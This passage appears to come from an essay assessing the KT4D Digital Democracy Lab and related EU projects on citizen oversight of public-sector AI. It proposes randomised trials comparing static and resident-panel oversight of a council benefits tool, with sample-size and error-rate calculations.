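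A council could resolve much of this by fixing the friction during each round and letting the panel revise it between rounds. Some parts should stay closed to revision even between rounds, such as security controls and steps required by national law. The council would have to publish a list of these parts and justify each one. Otherwise, it could use the phrase "when possible" to keep parts closed merely because opening them would be inconvenient.

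The paper is also inconsistent about how people reacted to the friction. It concludes that they responded to both planned and unplanned friction "not with frustration or disengagement" but with curiosity and critique. Earlier, it says that some glitches, such as confusing interfaces and limited responsiveness, were more frustrating than fruitful. The earlier account is more believable, and the frustration matters because people with little time or little confidence with computers are the most likely to give up. A short anonymous questionnaire after each exercise would have shown who was frustrated and by what.

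### What followed in 2025 and 2026

KT4D seems to have narrowed its ambitions for the Lab. Demos Helsinki lists creating a Digital Democracy Lab platform for citizen participation among the project's aims. KT4D's *Digital Democracy Lab Handbook factsheet* (2025) still presents the Demonstrator as a pilot system for supporting deliberation in mini-publics. But in 2026, Mariani and colleagues described the Lab as a one-day workshop and explicitly not a platform for others to implement. They see its main purpose as teaching people to question AI systems, including people who may later commission or help design one.

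This is a reasonable use of what the team learned, and it is easier to defend than control over public decisions. Someone who has argued about a chatbot's sources may ask better questions when the council proposes a benefits tool. A follow-up interview six months later could examine whether they do.

KT4D's *The Digital Democracy Lab Handbook* (2026) draws on this experience to give public servants, facilitators and civic technologists "recipes" for designing, running and evaluating discussions supported by AI. The project calls these recipes tested. The handbook's record links it to the paper on the four workshops, so "tested" probably means that facilitators had tried the exercises, not that anyone had compared them with alternatives. CORDIS's *Knowledge Technologies for Democracy*, the EU's list of the project's results, includes the handbook, the final software and a report on the project's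 meetings with stakeholders, but no second trial of the Lab.

In *Framework for Democratic AI Governance*, Ojanen, Björk and colleagues (2026) take the project's ideas in a different direction, arguing that democratic safeguards should cover an AI system's design, data and development as well as its use. They argue that AI affects democracy most visibly when an organisation uses a system, but that without earlier safeguards, private companies make influential choices before the public gets involved. For example, a benefits panel that can adjust only the refusal threshold cannot influence which income records the supplier uses to build the tool.

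Ojanen and colleagues worked with policy experts on a roadmap to 2035 that covers the enforcement of regulation, public AI infrastructure, investment, AI literacy, and research and standards. Public infrastructure could help a council whose supplier refuses to change the tool, although the council would have to maintain the system itself. The roadmap addresses conditions that a workshop cannot create, but it provides no evidence that panels make better decisions.

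The other projects in Mariani and colleagues' chapter have some of what the Lab lacked. ORBIS developed AI tools for public discussion with six pilot organisations. Human moderators check the AI-generated content, and the software shows how many contributions support each policy recommendation. ITHACA consulted citizens' juries that included marginalised people in Brașov, Romania, and Martin, Slovakia. Participants wanted to follow what happened to their contributions and to be able to get a response from a human. Some recalled feeling ignored or judged in earlier public debates.

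AI4GOV deals more directly with AI in public services and has drawn up 15 requirements, including human oversight and redress. It is also developing a self-assessment that treats a score of 70% or more as compliant. Mariani and colleagues contrast its formal safeguards with KT4D's reliance on reflective design and collective responsibility. However, if all 15 requirements counted equally, a system could fail completely on oversight, accountability, redress and public engagement and still be rated compliant, with a score of 73%, by fully meeting the other 11.

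All four projects were still closer to the design stage than to proof that they worked. Mariani and colleagues write that widely adopted applications of human-centred AI in democratic settings remain scarce, or at least poorly documented.

### A stronger test

An inexpensive first step would be to test whether the Lab's frictions make people more critical. Researchers could randomly assign 40 groups of six people either to the Lab's procedure or to an ordinary chatbot, with the same facilitators and amount of time. Each group would receive a policy paper containing five planted errors, such as a figure that contradicts its source. If groups using the Lab's procedure found more of the errors without rejecting more of the correct statements, the frictions would have been useful. Earlier friction experiments tested individuals, so this one would also show whether the effect carries over to groups.

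Testing democratic control requires a live system that makes or prepares decisions about people. If many councils used the same benefits tool, an independent evaluator would first measure each council's error rate and pair similar councils. The evaluator would then randomly assign one council in each pair to static oversight and the other to dynamic oversight for at least two years.

In the static councils, caseworkers would review refusals and applicants could appeal, but who could intervene, when, and what they could change would stay fixed from the start. The dynamic councils would keep both safeguards and add a residents' panel. Every six months, the panel would meet, study appeals and error rates, and change the rules, the threshold or where friction is placed. The council could reject a change only on grounds set in advance. The panel could also revise its own procedures.

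Both groups must receive the same money and the same information. A panel costs about €200,000 a year in the earlier estimate, enough for roughly three more caseworkers. If the static councils received no matching funds, the trial would partly measure the effect of a larger budget. If only the panels saw monthly error rates, any improvement might come from tracking errors rather than from the panels themselves.

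To measure error rates, assessors who do not know which group a council belongs to would re-examine random samples of refusals and payments, using the same legal standard everywhere. They should report wrong refusals and wrong payments separately. In the earlier panel example, raising the cost ratio from 1 to 4 cut wrong refusals from 3,000 to 530 but added 3,730 wrong payments. The total number of errors rises from 3,000 to 4,260, but if a wrong refusal counts four times as much as a wrong payment, the weighted total falls from 12,000 to 5,850.

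The panel would therefore look worse by one measure and twice as good by the other, although the second measure uses the panel's own ratio. Reducing wrong refusals without increasing wrong payments would be a clearer improvement, because changing the threshold alone cannot normally achieve this.

The trial would have to be large. About 26% of refusals are wrong after the caseworker's review in the benefits example. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. If every file were independent, the number needed in each group would be

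n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.26 − 0.20)² ≈ 767

But files from the same council resemble one another because the same staff handle them under the same rules. The evaluator must therefore multiply n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of files per council and ρ measures how similar they are. With 100 files per council and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so each group needs about 2,290 refusals from 23 councils.

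Examining more files per council does little to reduce the number of councils needed. With 400 files each, the trial would still need 18 councils per group. A single city therefore cannot settle the question, however many files it examines. A national benefits agency could randomise its local offices instead, if the law let them use different rules.

To assess equity, the evaluator would compare wrong refusals among, for example, immigrants, disabled people and people with several jobs. A group that accounts for 5% of refusals would contribute only about 115 of the 2,290 files, which gives a margin of error of at least eight percentage points. The evaluator should therefore sample extra files from small groups, and should also record who joins the panels and who drops out.

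**Time.** A panel might reduce errors but make applicants wait longer. The evaluator would record how long applicants wait for a correct decision, how many hours staff and residents spend, and how long a fault lasts after the first evidence of it. Nobody should plant faults in a live benefits system to measure this, but the evaluator could compare how quickly the councils respond to a change in how employers report wages, which would affect them all at once.

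Each council would keep a public log of proposed changes, its response to each, and the date each adopted change took effect. Dropping the income rule may matter more than adding ten sentences to a refusal letter, so the evaluator would need to do more than count changes. The evaluator could run the same 1,000 old files through the tool before and after each change and count how many of the tool's proposals differ. If almost none do, the panel has had little influence on decisions.

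The trial cannot leave people with wrong decisions for the sake of a clean comparison. Whenever assessors find a wrong refusal, the council must correct it, whichever group it belongs to. If they find that a rule is unlawful, every council must stop using it. The evaluator should accept that these corrections would shrink the difference between the groups.

With enough councils, it would be especially useful to add a third group, in which committees of officials, without residents, had the same information, budget and power to revise the tool as the residents' panels. If the committees and panels reduced errors equally, the benefit would come from regular revision rather than from who did it. Residents could still claim a right to decide how the council weighs wrong refusals against wrong payments, but they could no longer claim that their involvement makes the tool more accurate.
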